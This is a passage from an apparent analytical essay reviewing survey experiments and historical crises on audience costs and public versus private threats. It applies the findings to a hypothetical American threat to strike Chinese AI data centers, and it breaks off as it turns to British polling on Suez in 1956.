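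The penalty is also too small to discourage bluffing. Approval was highest when the foreign government gave way, so it was at least the 55 percent recorded for a successful war. If it was exactly 55 percent, a president who secretly intends to retreat if defied gets 55 percent approval when the target yields and 24 percent when it does not, compared with 35 percent for staying out. Bluffing then raises the president's expected approval whenever the chance that the target yields is above about 35 percent, and a target that followed American polling would know this.

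Trager and Vavreck found that Democratic and Republican presidents lose about as much approval as each other for breaking a threat, but Republicans lose more for losing a war. After a failed campaign, 47 percent approved of a Democratic president and 34 percent of a Republican. Trager and Vavreck's explanation is that voters expect Republicans to be readier to use force, so they suspect that a Republican's lost war was unnecessary but assume that a Democrat had good reason to fight.

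Independent voters showed the pattern most strongly. They gave a Republican president 43 percent approval for staying out and 26 percent for losing a war, so a broken threat would have to lower his approval among them by more than 17 points before losing a war became the better choice. A Democrat got 29 percent for staying out and 37 percent for losing. If this is how independents think, Beijing should take a public threat from a Democratic president more seriously than the same threat from a Republican. But fewer than 50 independents read each story, and about half of them read about a president of each party, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

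Respondents in October 2008 might also have been thinking of George W. Bush and Iraq. To check, Trager and Vavreck ran a third experiment on 664 students after the election, in which the president was always a Democrat but had a reputation as either a hawk or a dove. The difference between hawks and doves closely matched the earlier difference between the parties, which suggests that respondents were reacting to the president's reputation rather than to memories of Bush.

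### From a vignette to a crisis

Taken at face value, the table implies that a president who cared only about approval should enter almost any such crisis. With only a 50 percent chance of winning, war would still bring him about 47 percent approval on average, compared with 35 percent for staying out. Presidents are plainly more reluctant than this. They probably care about much besides approval, and people who read about a war in a survey are probably more tolerant of it than people who live through one. Both make it harder to infer a president's willingness to fight from a survey.

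The surveys also make broken threats unusually easy to notice, because respondents read about the threat and the retreat within a few sentences. Trager and Vavreck, following Tomz, even listed the facts of the story at the top of each page of questions so that respondents would not forget them. Voters outside a survey get no such reminder. Months may pass between a warning about a training run and clear evidence that the run has finished, and the president will be talking about other things in the meantime. An invasion is visible, but if a laboratory quietly carried on with a forbidden project, most people might never learn that anyone had defied the president.

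On the other hand, a real ultimatum to China would dominate the news for weeks, and if the president backed down, his opponents would make sure that people remembered it. A few lines in a survey about an unnamed country can hardly convey that humiliation. Trager and Vavreck expect such reactions from the opposition and the media to make the penalty less predictable than it was in their experiments. This is a problem because a leader who wants to bind himself needs a penalty that he and his rival can both estimate in advance.

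The experiments also measure something narrower than what leaders fear. Tomz, like Trager and Vavreck, asked whether people approved of how the president handled one situation, not whether they approved of his performance in general or how they would vote. Somebody may dislike the way a president dealt with China and still support him because of the economy or abortion. The surveys don't show how many of the people whom an empty threat turned against the president's handling of a crisis would also change their vote. If one in five did, to pick a number for illustration, Tomz's 16-point effect would shrink to about 3 points. That could decide a close election, but a president in his final term, or one with a comfortable lead, would have little to worry about.

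Party loyalty can affect a president's approval more than a broken threat does. Among Democratic respondents in the 2008 experiment, 56 percent approved of a Democratic president who stayed out, but only 17 percent approved of a Republican who did the same. The president's party alone made a difference of 39 points, more than three times the effect of the broken threat.

Records of which leaders lost office are even less encouraging. Trager and Vavreck cite a 2004 study by Chiozza and Goemans which found that democratic leaders who won a concession in a crisis could not expect to stay in power longer than those who fought or stayed out, and that those who won wars could not expect to outlast those who lost them. In the surveys, by contrast, such outcomes moved approval by 15 points or more. Both findings may be right, because leaders tend to choose wars they expect to win or to survive losing.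 This same selection effect led researchers to use experiments. Or foreign crises may have little effect on democratic elections, in which case voters could sincerely disapprove of a retreat without giving the leader much reason to avoid one.

Most of these vignettes also describe an army crossing a border. *Trade Rage* (Casler and Clark 2021) applied the method to American threats to impose tariffs, and named China as the target in some versions. But none of the experiments described here involves a threat against an AI project. An invasion has an obvious victim and a definite outcome, whereas the harm from a rival's AI system lies in the future, and experts disagree about whether it will come at all. Respondents might be less angry at a president who did not act against such a danger, or they might be angrier if they believed that their own country was at risk.

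The closest substitute comes from another part of the seven-country study, which asked whether people would support attacking a foreign country's nuclear sites to stop it from building a bomb. On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 3.4 in the United States and 4.0 in Israel, but only 2.6 in Germany and 2.3 in Japan. People in all seven countries were more willing to support joining an international mission for the same purpose, with an average of 3.9 among Americans. The scenario included no earlier threat, so the results don't measure how much support a leader would lose by backing down. They suggest that many Americans are willing in principle to use force against a dangerous technology before it is finished. But the country in the scenario had no nuclear weapons yet and traded little with the respondents' own. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and is one of America's largest trading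 partners, so support for bombing its data centers could be much lower.

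## What citizens object to and how leaders escape the penalty

The disapproval that Tomz measured may combine anger at leaders for breaking their word with dislike of the threat itself. Only the anger gives leaders a reason to carry out a threat, because people who dislike the threat will hold it against them whether or not they follow through.

### The part of the penalty that binds

Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two reactions by adding a third version of the story. In the first two, the president either stays out or threatens force and backs down. In the third, he threatens force and then uses it. The belligerence cost is how far respondents rate this third president below the one who stayed out, and it measures the penalty for resorting to threats and force at all. The inconsistency cost is how much lower still they rate the president who backed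 down. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues reproduce the original American results in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*. On a seven-point scale, the belligerence cost was 0.56 and the inconsistency cost 0.80, for a full audience cost of 1.36.

This split can determine whether a threat commits a leader to act. In the earlier example, a leader loses 4 by living with a rival's AI project and 6 by striking it, so an audience cost of 3 commits him to strike. Suppose that the 3 divides in the same proportions as in the American sample, into about 1.2 for belligerence and 1.8 for inconsistency. He now loses the 1.2 even if he keeps his word, which brings his total loss to 7.2 if he strikes and 7 if he retreats, so he retreats. A survey of his voters would have found an audience cost of 3, above the 2 needed to commit him, but he still would not have carried out his threat. Like a sunk cost, the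 belligerence cost may deter some leaders from bluffing, but it gives them no reason to strike once they have made the threat.

Bassan-Nygate and colleagues repeated the three-way comparison in their seven democracies in 2023. A plus sign in the table means that approval rose.

| Sample | Threatening and fighting, compared with staying out | Backing down, compared with fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 |
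| United States | +0.38 | −1.02 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 |
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| United States, original study | −0.56 | −0.80 |

Americans now rated the president who threatened and fought above the one who stayed out. This reward for belligerence offset part of their anger at the retreat, which is why the newer study found an American audience cost less than half the original size. The anger itself, which is the part of the cost that holds a president to a threat, did not shrink and may have grown, from 0.80 to 1.02. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues suggest that American involvement in the war in Ukraine may have made fighting more popular.

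The usual measure of audience costs can therefore mislead about which leaders are under pressure to carry out their threats. Israel had one of the larger audience costs of the seven countries, but most of it came from dislike of force, and an Israeli prime minister would gain little approval by carrying out a threat. India had the smallest audience cost, yet an Indian leader who backed down lost 0.82 points of approval compared with one who fought.

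Hawkish citizens punish a leader more for backing down than dovish ones do. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues scored hawkishness from 1 to 5. Their estimates imply that people at the dovish end rate a leader 0.46 points lower for threatening and fighting than for staying out, and another 0.39 lower if he threatens and backs down. People at the hawkish end rate him 0.90 higher for threatening and fighting than for staying out, but 1.35 lower for backing down than for fighting. A president who depends on hawkish voters is thus under more than three times as much pressure to keep his word as one who depends on doves. But hawks like fighting whether or not a leader has promised it, so some of the anger this method attributes to inconsistency must be disappointment that there was no war.

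### Broken threats and broken promises

Researchers can remove that disappointment from the measurement by varying the president's words and deeds independently. Levy, McKoy and colleagues did this in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, using 2,226 Americans recruited on MTurk in the summer of 2014. In their scenario, a country invades its neighbor, and the president says either that the United States will stay out or that it will send forces if the attack continues. The attack continues, and he either sends forces or does not. The table shows the share of respondents who approved.

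| What the president had said | He did not fight | He fought |
|---|---|---|
| The country would stay out | 51% | 41% |
| The country would send forces | 29% | 53% |

Respondents were about equally content with peace and war as long as the president did what he had said he would do. He lost 22 points by breaking a threat and 12 by breaking a promise to stay out. A president who had promised to stay out was 10 points better off not fighting, while one who had threatened was 24 points better off fighting. His words alone shifted his political incentive to fight by 34 points, which is the clearest experimental evidence that a public threat can make it harder for a leader to back down.

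The 34 points are probably too high an estimate for a threat against an AI project. This figure comes from comparing a threat with an explicit promise of peace, and a president who had kept quiet might fall somewhere in between. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* also repeated the experiment in 2021 and did not reproduce the 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out, which would leave a shift of about 22. The story also mentioned no casualties and did not say how the war ended, so nothing in it would have turned respondents against the president who fought.

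Levy and colleagues also asked respondents how the president's conduct had affected the country's standing. Respondents' punishment of both kinds of broken commitment was strongly linked to a belief that other countries would doubt future American commitments. It had a weaker and less consistent link to their opinion of the president's competence.

### Competence and policy

William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019). They argue that voters mainly judge whether a leader is competent, meaning able to bring about the outcome voters wanted or expected. Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, reports that perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did.

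Two of Nomikos and Sambanis's tests bear on the earlier experiments. In one, American respondents judged either their own president or a named foreign leader. They penalized foreign leaders for backing down too, which concern for America's reputation cannot explain. In the other, respondents were told whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When the advisers were optimistic, respondents thought less of a president who stayed out, so backing down looked less bad by comparison and the measured audience cost fell.

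The result for foreign leaders weakens the idea that voters are defending the national honor, but it does less damage to the theory of audience costs. A president who loses support for breaking his word has a reason to keep it, whatever his voters' motives are. The finding about competence is more damaging. If voters care about the result, they will be as angry with a president who said nothing while a country fell as with one who threatened to defend it and then didn't, so the threat gives him no further reason to fight. Smith's theory also rests on competence, but in it voters treat the abandoned threat as evidence that the leader is inept. Nomikos argues that a leader who retreats from a war nobody wanted has not shown himself inept. He cites a poll in which only 12 percent of Americans supported a preemptive attack on Iran, and infers that they would forgive any amount of tough talk that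 did not lead to one. By the same reasoning, a threat to bomb a Chinese data center would bind a president only if voters already wanted him to do it.

*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) raises a similar doubt about trade rather than war. About 3,500 Americans read that the president had restricted imports of cheap European metal brackets to protect an American manufacturer. Some had first read an argument that the restrictions would violate free trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. Approval was 68.8 percent without this argument and 58.0 percent with it.

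Chaudoin then divided the respondents by their general views on trade. The treaty argument lowered approval by 5 points among supporters of free trade and by 6 among protectionists, and chance could explain either drop. 89 percent of protectionists still approved of a president who they knew was breaking an agreement. Among people with no view on trade, the argument lowered approval by 14 points. Chaudoin concludes that consistency matters mainly to people who care little which policy the government adopts.

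The evidence for this is only suggestive. Among people with no view, a vacuous argument that the restrictions would have "adverse consequences" also lowered approval by almost 8 points. The experiment could not reliably distinguish this effect from the treaty argument's. The treaty argument also mentioned a lawsuit, so respondents may have feared the consequences more than they minded the broken agreement. A follow-up survey supports Chaudoin's conclusion better. In that survey, the treaty argument lowered the president's approval by about 10 points among ordinary respondents but only 2 among those who had just answered questions linking foreign trade to American job losses.

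Few voters are likely to have a settled opinion about striking data centers, so at first many might care whether the president kept his word. A crisis would soon give them opinions, and after a week of news coverage about the risk of nuclear war, they might become more like Chaudoin's primed respondents, caring much less about what the president had said than about what they wanted him to do next.

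### Giving a reason

A leader who wants to back down can say that the facts have changed. Levy and colleagues told some respondents that the president had dropped his threat after receiving new information that involvement was not in the American interest, and that military experts agreed. Approval of the retreat rose from 29 to 65 percent. A president with this excuse had 14 points more approval than one who had said all along that he would stay out, and 12 points more than one who carried out his threat, so retreating was in his political interest.

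Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz devised this test in a 2012 study and found a weaker result. According to Levy and colleagues, 39 percent of respondents in that study approved of a president who backed down citing new information, compared with 33 percent for one who never got involved, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even so, the new information removed the penalty for backing down. Levy and colleagues later separated the new intelligence from the experts' agreement and found that either one softened the public's reaction, though the intelligence did so slightly more.

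Respondents in these surveys had no reason to doubt that the information was real. In an actual crisis, the opposition would say that the president had lost his nerve and was using the intelligence as an excuse. But voters may be easy to satisfy. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, ran an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition in which the leader who failed to carry out his threat was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Trump and Obama could both reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", a justification that contains no new facts. Even Democrats, who doubted Trump's credibility, accepted it from him. In a dispute over AI, a president could announce that revised intelligence showed a rival's training run to be smaller or less advanced than he had feared, and few people outside the government could contradict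 him.

Party loyalty gave leaders less protection. Evers and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump, who had boasted that he could shoot somebody on Fifth Avenue without losing voters. This is compatible with the 39-point gap between the parties in Trager and Vavreck's survey, because approval can start at very different levels in the two parties and still fall by similar amounts when a president breaks his word. Evers and colleagues ran their experiment before Trump took office, however, and his supporters may have become more forgiving since. On this evidence, a president who dropped a threat against a Chinese laboratory should expect to lose some of his own party's voters unless he gave them a reason for backing down.

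### Doing less, or promising less

In most experiments, the president either uses force or does nothing. Lin-Greenberg's *Backing up, not backing down* (2019) points out that real leaders often do something in between, such as imposing sanctions after threatening military action, and treats this substitution as a way to reduce audience costs.

A substitute can free a leader from his threat by removing only part of the penalty. Suppose the leader in the earlier example still loses 6 by striking and 7 by retreating, but this time the 7 includes an audience cost of 3 that comes entirely from anger at his inconsistency. He can impose sanctions that cost his own economy 0.5 and do nothing to stop the rival's project, but satisfy enough voters to cut the audience cost to 1. He then loses 4 for the project, 0.5 for the sanctions and 1 at home, for a total of 5.5, so he no longer has a reason to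 strike. For his threat to be credible, he must lose more by retreating than by striking even when he retreats in the way that looks most respectable. Tighter export controls on advanced chips would be the obvious substitute for a strike on a data center, and a president could describe them as tough action against the same danger.

A leader can prepare an escape in advance by wording his commitment vaguely. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, the penalty was more than a third smaller when the president was vague about what he would do. A leader can also be vague about what the other side must do to trigger action. Levy and colleagues suspect that this matters too, because people can more easily tell that a leader has broken his word when he has specified the trigger. They suggest that people may have judged the broken promise to stay out less harshly because they took it to apply only for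 the time being, but they did not test this idea by varying the wording.

Making a vague threat serves a leader less well than finding an excuse later, because the target can tell from the start how much room the leader has to back down. A president who had warned Beijing only against "dangerous" AI development, for example, could say afterward that the training run was not dangerous.

### When the public is glad of the retreat

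Leaders may face no penalty for backing down from some threats. Casler and Clark found that Americans disapprove of a president who threatens to raise tariffs but generally support him when he backs down. Respondents' written comments suggested they worried about paying higher prices. In Kertzer and Brutger's terms, a tariff threat carries a belligerence cost and little or no inconsistency cost, so public opinion does not help commit the president to carrying it out. The same could be true of a threat to strike a Chinese data center if people expected to suffer from the retaliation.

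Real tariff reversals provide only limited evidence on this point, even though pollsters measure presidential approval almost continuously. A change in approval between the threat and the retreat would combine annoyance at the threat, relief that it was over and reactions to prices, stock markets and unrelated news. The people most pleased by the retreat might also be those whom the threat had alarmed, leaving overall approval unchanged. Polls also cannot show how the same public would have rated a president who had made no threat, or one who had imposed the tariffs.

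The target can also help a leader retreat. *Untying Hands* (2022) identifies three methods: a counterthreat, a reassurance, and an appeal to norms that makes backing down look like proper conduct. In experiments, these reduced both the public penalty for backing down and the perceived damage to the country's reputation. A target that plans to defy a threat has good reason to try them, since its safety depends on the other side being able to back down. Beijing could threaten to retaliate, offer assurances about how it would use a new AI system, or argue that decent countries don't bomb civilian laboratories. Either of the last two would give American voters a reason to forgive a president who changed his mind.

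## How the target reads a public threat

The surveys described so far mostly measure how a leader's own citizens react to an empty threat. Their reaction can deter a foreign government only if that government expects it. Foreign leaders may not consider it at all. Historians have found little sign that Nikita Khrushchev considered how Americans would react if John F. Kennedy backed down over Cuba.

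### What Americans expect of a foreign public

In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026), Takei, Moon and Imada reversed Tomz's experiment by questioning citizens of the target. In October 2025 they recruited 1,404 Americans through Prolific, an online survey service, and matched them to the national population by age and gender. In the story, Country A objects to an American military base in Country B, its neighbor and rival. In one version, A's leader makes no threat. In the other, he warns that his country will remove the base by force unless the Americans leave, but he does nothing after the United States declares that the base will stay.

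The researchers also varied whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship. They randomly placed it in Europe or the Middle East, since respondents might otherwise picture a European country when they read about a democracy.

Respondents first judged how likely Country A was to attack if the base stayed. They then learned that A had not attacked, and estimated whether A's people approved of how their leader had handled the dispute. The table shows how the threat changed their answers, in percentage points.

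| Effect of the threat | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought an attack likely | +21.8 | +23.7 |
| Share who thought A's people approved, after the retreat | −27.1 | −30.0 |

The empty threat lowered expected approval by 28.6 points across both kinds of government. Chance could easily explain the small differences between the columns. An American might therefore expect a Chinese leader to lose approval for backing down, as an elected leader would, although disapproval matters less to a leader whom the public cannot remove.

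Foreigners expect a larger penalty than Americans imposed in the earlier surveys, where an empty threat lowered approval by 11 to 24 points. The surveys used different stories and questions, so the comparison is rough. But if foreigners overestimate the penalty, the error helps the threatener, because deterrence depends on what the target believes.

Most of the 22-to-24-point rise in credibility may have little to do with audience costs. People can infer from any threat that the leader is thinking about attacking, whether or not the threat makes it harder for him to back down, and this experiment included no private threat for comparison. In an earlier experiment with 1,203 Americans, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats in International Crises* (Takei, 2023) compared the two and found that both made a country look more resolved, with public threats doing so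 only slightly more.

Takei and colleagues also compared an empty threat only with staying out. That comparison suited their question of whether foreigners notice a penalty at all, but it doesn't show whether foreigners expect a leader to lose more support by retreating than by attacking.

### From survey respondents to officials

Takei and colleagues surveyed ordinary citizens partly because few officials answer surveys, and a small sample can easily miss a modest effect. They also argue that the public's view of a foreign threat matters because it influences what officials want. As evidence that citizens and officials reason alike, they cite a 2021 study by Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo on how people judge a state's resolve. Its findings from the American public largely held among decision makers from the Israeli parliament.

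The same three scholars had already tested costly signals on Knesset decision makers. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) found that tying hands and sinking costs both affected how leaders and the public assessed resolve. Politicians can evidently follow the logic when a researcher sets it out, but it is less clear whether they would look for it unprompted. Takei and colleagues cite Yarhi-Milo's finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. A public sample can show that most people can follow the reasoning, but not how much weight an official gives it when that official has intelligence reports to read and a settled opinion of the other side.

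The size of the penalty matters too. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) told 1,707 Americans that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each respondent read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
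|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands: X pays only if it breaks its threat | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk: X has already paid | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installments: X will pay over time, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible: X has paid, but recovers the cost if it carries out its threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

The wording differs from row to row, so the useful comparisons are within a row. A small penalty for retreating made the threat no more believable than no penalty. Observers may reason, as Fearon had conjectured, that a leader who risks only a little isn't willing to risk more. An extreme penalty made the threat more believable, but by less than half a point. If Beijing regarded the loss of a few points in the polls as a small penalty, an American president would gain little credibility by risking it.

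This pattern may also explain a discouraging result from games Quek ran in 2016, in which the cost was also 2 out of 10. Players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but opponents gave way equally often whether or not a player had sunk them.

Only the reducible cost worked when it was small. Quek's examples of reducible costs include building bomb shelters and evacuating civilians from a border, which cost money now but make a war less painful. A government could do much the same by preparing its own data centers and power grid for retaliation. In the running example, preparations that lowered the cost of a strike from 6 to 5 would halve the audience cost needed to bind the leader, from 2 to 1. The target could observe these preparations without knowing anything about the leader's voters.

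### Public and private words over Berlin

Surveys make sure respondents notice the threat, whereas Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied officials who had to pick threats out of everything else that reached them. They collected over 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union tried to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. The documents included American telegrams recording what Soviet officials said in private, a monitoring service's translations of Soviet public statements, and White House papers showing how American officials interpreted these statements.

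The researchers sorted about 1,900 passages by hand according to whether they contained expressions or perceptions of Soviet willingness to use force, then trained a statistical model to sort the rest. They also collected 91 hostile acts from newspaper reports; most of the acts were delays to military convoys. They could then estimate how many more White House documents would contain concern about Soviet resolve after one more act or statement.

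One more hostile act eventually raised the number by about 12 percent of its weekly average. A threatening private statement by a senior Soviet official raised it by about 5 percent. A public one raised it by about 3 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Katagiri and Min conclude that private statements influenced the White House more than public ones, the reverse of what audience cost theory predicts. But their estimate for public statements is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as that of private ones. The evidence is stronger that actions had more influence than either kind of statement. Even that finding rests on counting documents, and an official can write about a threat without believing it.

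Katagiri and Min attribute this to noise in public statements. The monitoring service recorded more than 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin alone, while only 13 of the US National Security Council's 172 meetings in those years explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin. Public statements also varied more than private ones in how threatening they were, because Moscow was addressing several audiences at once.

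To bind a leader, a public threat has to address his own citizens, which gives the target a reason to dismiss it as domestic politics. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Richard Nixon's administration put American forces on high alert to show resolve. Many Soviet leaders, puzzled by the alert, decided that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Chinese officials could easily draw a similar conclusion if a president issued a warning on AI during an election campaign.

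The Berlin evidence may still understate the effect of a single clear ultimatum, because most of the public statements were routine and leaders rarely issue formal ultimatums. The speakers were also Soviet officials, who may have had little to fear from their own public. Katagiri and Min looked separately at the most dangerous months of 1961 and found public statements noisier then too, but those months contained too few weeks to estimate effects on the White House. Framel's *Assessing Credibility* (2023), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, found that Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes believed each other's private messages even though each knew the other might be bluffing. Public and private signals usually pointed the same way in that crisis, so it is hard to tell which persuaded anyone.

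### The target has an audience too

A target that reads the threat correctly may still refuse to yield, because its leader also has to answer to the public at home. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2016) examined this with 2,500 American adults in summer 2012. Respondents read that the United States and Russia both claimed a resource-rich area of the Arctic. In one version, the Russian leader called for negotiations with international participation. In the other, he declared that the area was Russia's by right and threatened to enforce that right on the battlefield. The dispute ended either in a negotiated division or in a war that killed about 1,500 troops on each side and gave the winner the whole area.

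| Outcome | Approval of the US president after moderate Russian words | After aggressive Russian words |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement giving the US less than half | 38% | 32% |
| War, which the US won | 28% | 46% |
| War, which the US lost | 24% | 18% |

After moderate words, every settlement was more popular than war, however likely victory was. After aggressive words, a president offered 20 percent of the territory would gain approval by fighting if he had at least a 40 percent chance of winning. If the offer was 30 percent, he needed a chance above 81 percent. Gottfried and Trager attribute the shift to how people judge fairness. People resent an outcome forced on them, even if they would have accepted the same outcome from a negotiation.

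The Russian threat seems to have had the most effect on the people least inclined to fight. Republican approval of a victorious war was about 55 percent whether or not the statement was aggressive, while Democratic approval was more than 40 points higher after the aggressive statement. The party figures are rough, because the story had 26 versions and fewer than a hundred people on average read each one. They suggest that a belligerent Chinese ultimatum could lose Beijing the support of Americans who would otherwise have argued for restraint.

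A demand that a country shut down its AI project offers that country nothing in return, which puts it at the bottom of Gottfried and Trager's scale. Only 29 percent of respondents approved of a president who gave up the whole territory, against 80 percent for one who split it equally. A public call for both countries to halt comparable training runs would be closer to the equal split. Resentment of a shutdown demand may be stronger than in the Arctic case, because respondents read that both claims to the territory were ambiguous, and few people would think that a foreign power had any claim to their own data centers.

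The aggressive Russian statement was both insulting and threatening, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the insult from that of the threat. A calm public warning might provoke less anger. The experiment also measured only American opinion, so it bears more directly on how the United States would react to a Chinese threat than on how China would react to an American one.

### How a private threat can work as well

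If publicity makes yielding harder, a threatener might do better to whisper. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, built a model of this choice in which both leaders have domestic audiences. It proceeds in three steps:

1. The threatener says nothing, makes a private threat or makes a public one.
2. The target yields or defies the threat.
3. If the target defies it, the threatener attacks or retreats.

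Making a threat public changes two of the payoffs. The threatener suffers an audience cost if he retreats at the third step, which makes his threat more believable, but the target also suffers one if it yields at the second. Leaders can bluff in private without fear of punishment at home, so the target rightly finds a private threat less believable. But the target also needs less convincing to yield to a private threat, because it can do so without humiliation.

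These effects can cancel out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the target loses 6 if it quietly gives up its AI project, 10 if it defies the threat and the threatener strikes, and nothing if it defies an empty threat. Facing a private threat, it should yield when it thinks a strike is more than 60 percent likely, since 10 × 0.6 = 6. Now suppose that yielding to a public threat also humiliates its leader, which adds 3 to the loss. The target would lose 9 by yielding, so it should hold out unless it thinks a strike is more than 90 percent likely.

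A public threat that the target thinks 85 percent likely to be real would therefore fail, while a private one at 65 percent would succeed. In general, if the target loses *L* by giving up the project and a further *h* from the humiliation, a private threat needs only *L*/(*L* + *h*) as much credibility as a public one to have the same effect. Here the fraction is two thirds. Kurizaki finds, in this sense, that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a public threat that the target fully believes.

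Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the Alaska boundary dispute. Theodore Roosevelt let the British government know privately that he would send troops if a tribunal failed to settle the border between Alaska and Canada. In 1903 the tribunal's British member sided with the Americans, and the British government could present the concession as a legal judgment.

The model still requires the target to find a private threat somewhat credible. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, describes one reason it might, proposed by the political scientist Anne Sartori. A state caught bluffing loses the ability to settle later disputes with words, so it has reason to be honest in private too. The United States and China could expect many disputes over AI, which would make a reputation for honesty valuable. But Trager notes that between bitter adversaries, threats that require no sacrifice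 to make sometimes change nobody's mind.

### When to warn in private

A public threat is worth the humiliation it inflicts on the target only if it convinces the target that an attack is much more likely. It can do this when the leader is already almost willing to attack. In the running example, a leader with an audience cost of 3 would back down from a private threat but carry out a public one. A target that knew this would yield only to the public threat, because it would lose 9 by yielding and 10 if attacked.

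If the risk of nuclear war raises the cost of a leader's strike from 6 to 60, an audience cost of 3 no longer affects his decision. The target thinks a strike equally unlikely whether the threat is public or private, but a public demand still adds 3 to what the target loses by yielding. A private warning is therefore better, though it may well fail too. This is probably the case for a missile strike on a Chinese or American data center. A private warning would probably also be better for a cyberattack, since that threat is already believable without an audience cost.

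A private threat is also safer when the other leader is likely to answer a public one with a public commitment of his own. In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, Ahmer Tarar and Bahar Leventoğlu model leaders who use public commitments to extract better terms. When both leaders make them, war can result even if each knows the other's resolve perfectly, because each has promised his public more than the other can concede. An American president who has pledged to stay ahead in AI has already made one of these two commitments.

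Complete secrecy is rare, however, and leaders mostly choose how much attention to draw to a threat, as *Untying Hands After Public Threats* points out. A private warning that leaked would still humiliate the target's leader, perhaps more than a public one would, because the leader would appear to have hidden it. The threatener can reduce this risk by telling few people and by letting the target's intelligence services see military preparations that its public will not notice.

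A private warning suits an AI project in one respect, because the target government can slow a training run without announcing it, while it can hardly withdraw an army unseen. But the government that made the threat may not see the slowdown either. Unless the target allowed some form of inspection, the threatening government could attack a project that had already stopped.

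## What the histories of real crises show

Between 2011 and 2014, several scholars searched the historical record for crises in which a leader bound himself by making a public threat, or an opponent gave in because he had done so, and they found very few. Models and surveys can't establish that either has ever happened, because models only show how a public threat would bind a leader, and surveys only measure how many people say they would mind if he broke it. It is hard to settle how far the shortage of cases counts against the theory, because the theory itself predicts that much of the evidence will be missing.

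### Choosing cases and setting a test

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises after 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They classified every such crisis involving the United States in a standard catalogue by how clear the threat was, whether a show of force accompanied it, and how the crisis ended. They surveyed other democracies' crises less formally. They then selected crises with a plain ultimatum or signs that the public was pressing the leader to stand firm. Audience cost theory should explain these crises most easily, so if audience costs had little effect in them, they would be unlikely to have more effect elsewhere.

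In each crisis, Snyder and Borghard checked four assumptions that they think the theory needs:

1. Leaders want to lock themselves in, so they make threats clear enough to do it.
2. The public cares whether a leader's deeds match his words, apart from whether it likes his policy.
3. An abandoned threat does political damage of its own, beyond the damage to national honor from giving way at all.
4. The target understands this and expects it to decide what the threatener does.

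They found no clear case in which a public opposed force before the threat and then punished the leader for not using it. They would have considered such a case conclusive evidence of audience costs, because only the leader's broken word could explain the public's anger.

This test is stricter than the theory, which requires only an additional penalty for backing down from a threat. Hawkish and dovish publics can both impose that penalty. But hawks punish a retreat more than doves do, so the publics most likely to impose audience costs are the ones whose anger a historian can most easily attribute to ordinary hawkishness.

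Schultz had raised a different objection to such searches in 2001, which was that leaders who expect a severe penalty for backing down rarely incur it. A target that knows about the penalty will also give in to the threats these leaders do make, which leaves even fewer retreats to study. This selection effect led other researchers to use surveys.

Snyder and Borghard accept that this selection effect exists but think Schultz's argument goes too far. Audience costs can influence a leader only if he runs a real risk of punishment, and leaders do sometimes abandon public threats, so scholars can check whether those leaders were punished. They can also search private records, because if fear of punishment shaped a crisis, the leader or his opponent should have mentioned it to somebody.

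That answer works for crises that took place, but not for threats that leaders considered and decided against, because those left no crisis to study. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the critics' ambivalence about the theory but argue that reconstructing a crisis step by step is much less effective for assessing audience costs than the critics believe.

### Suez, 1956

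On July 26, 1956, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal, which a British and French company ran. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, feared for Britain's oil supply and trade and hoped to remove Nasser from power. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, feared that Nasser's success would encourage the rebels in Algeria. When negotiations failed, the two governments went ahead with a secret plan in which Israel would invade Egypt and give them a pretext to seize the canal.

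Israel attacked on October 29. Britain and France then gave both sides 12 hours to withdraw ten miles from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to intervene in whatever strength was necessary if either side refused. Nasser defied them. Britain and France bombed his airfields, but after several days they held only a small area at the canal's northern end. Moscow threatened missile attacks on London and Paris, and Washington threatened to cut Britain off from dollars while the pound was already weak. On November 6 the British cabinet accepted a ceasefire. Mollet wanted to continue but could not do so alone.

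British pollsters had been asking about the crisis since the summer.

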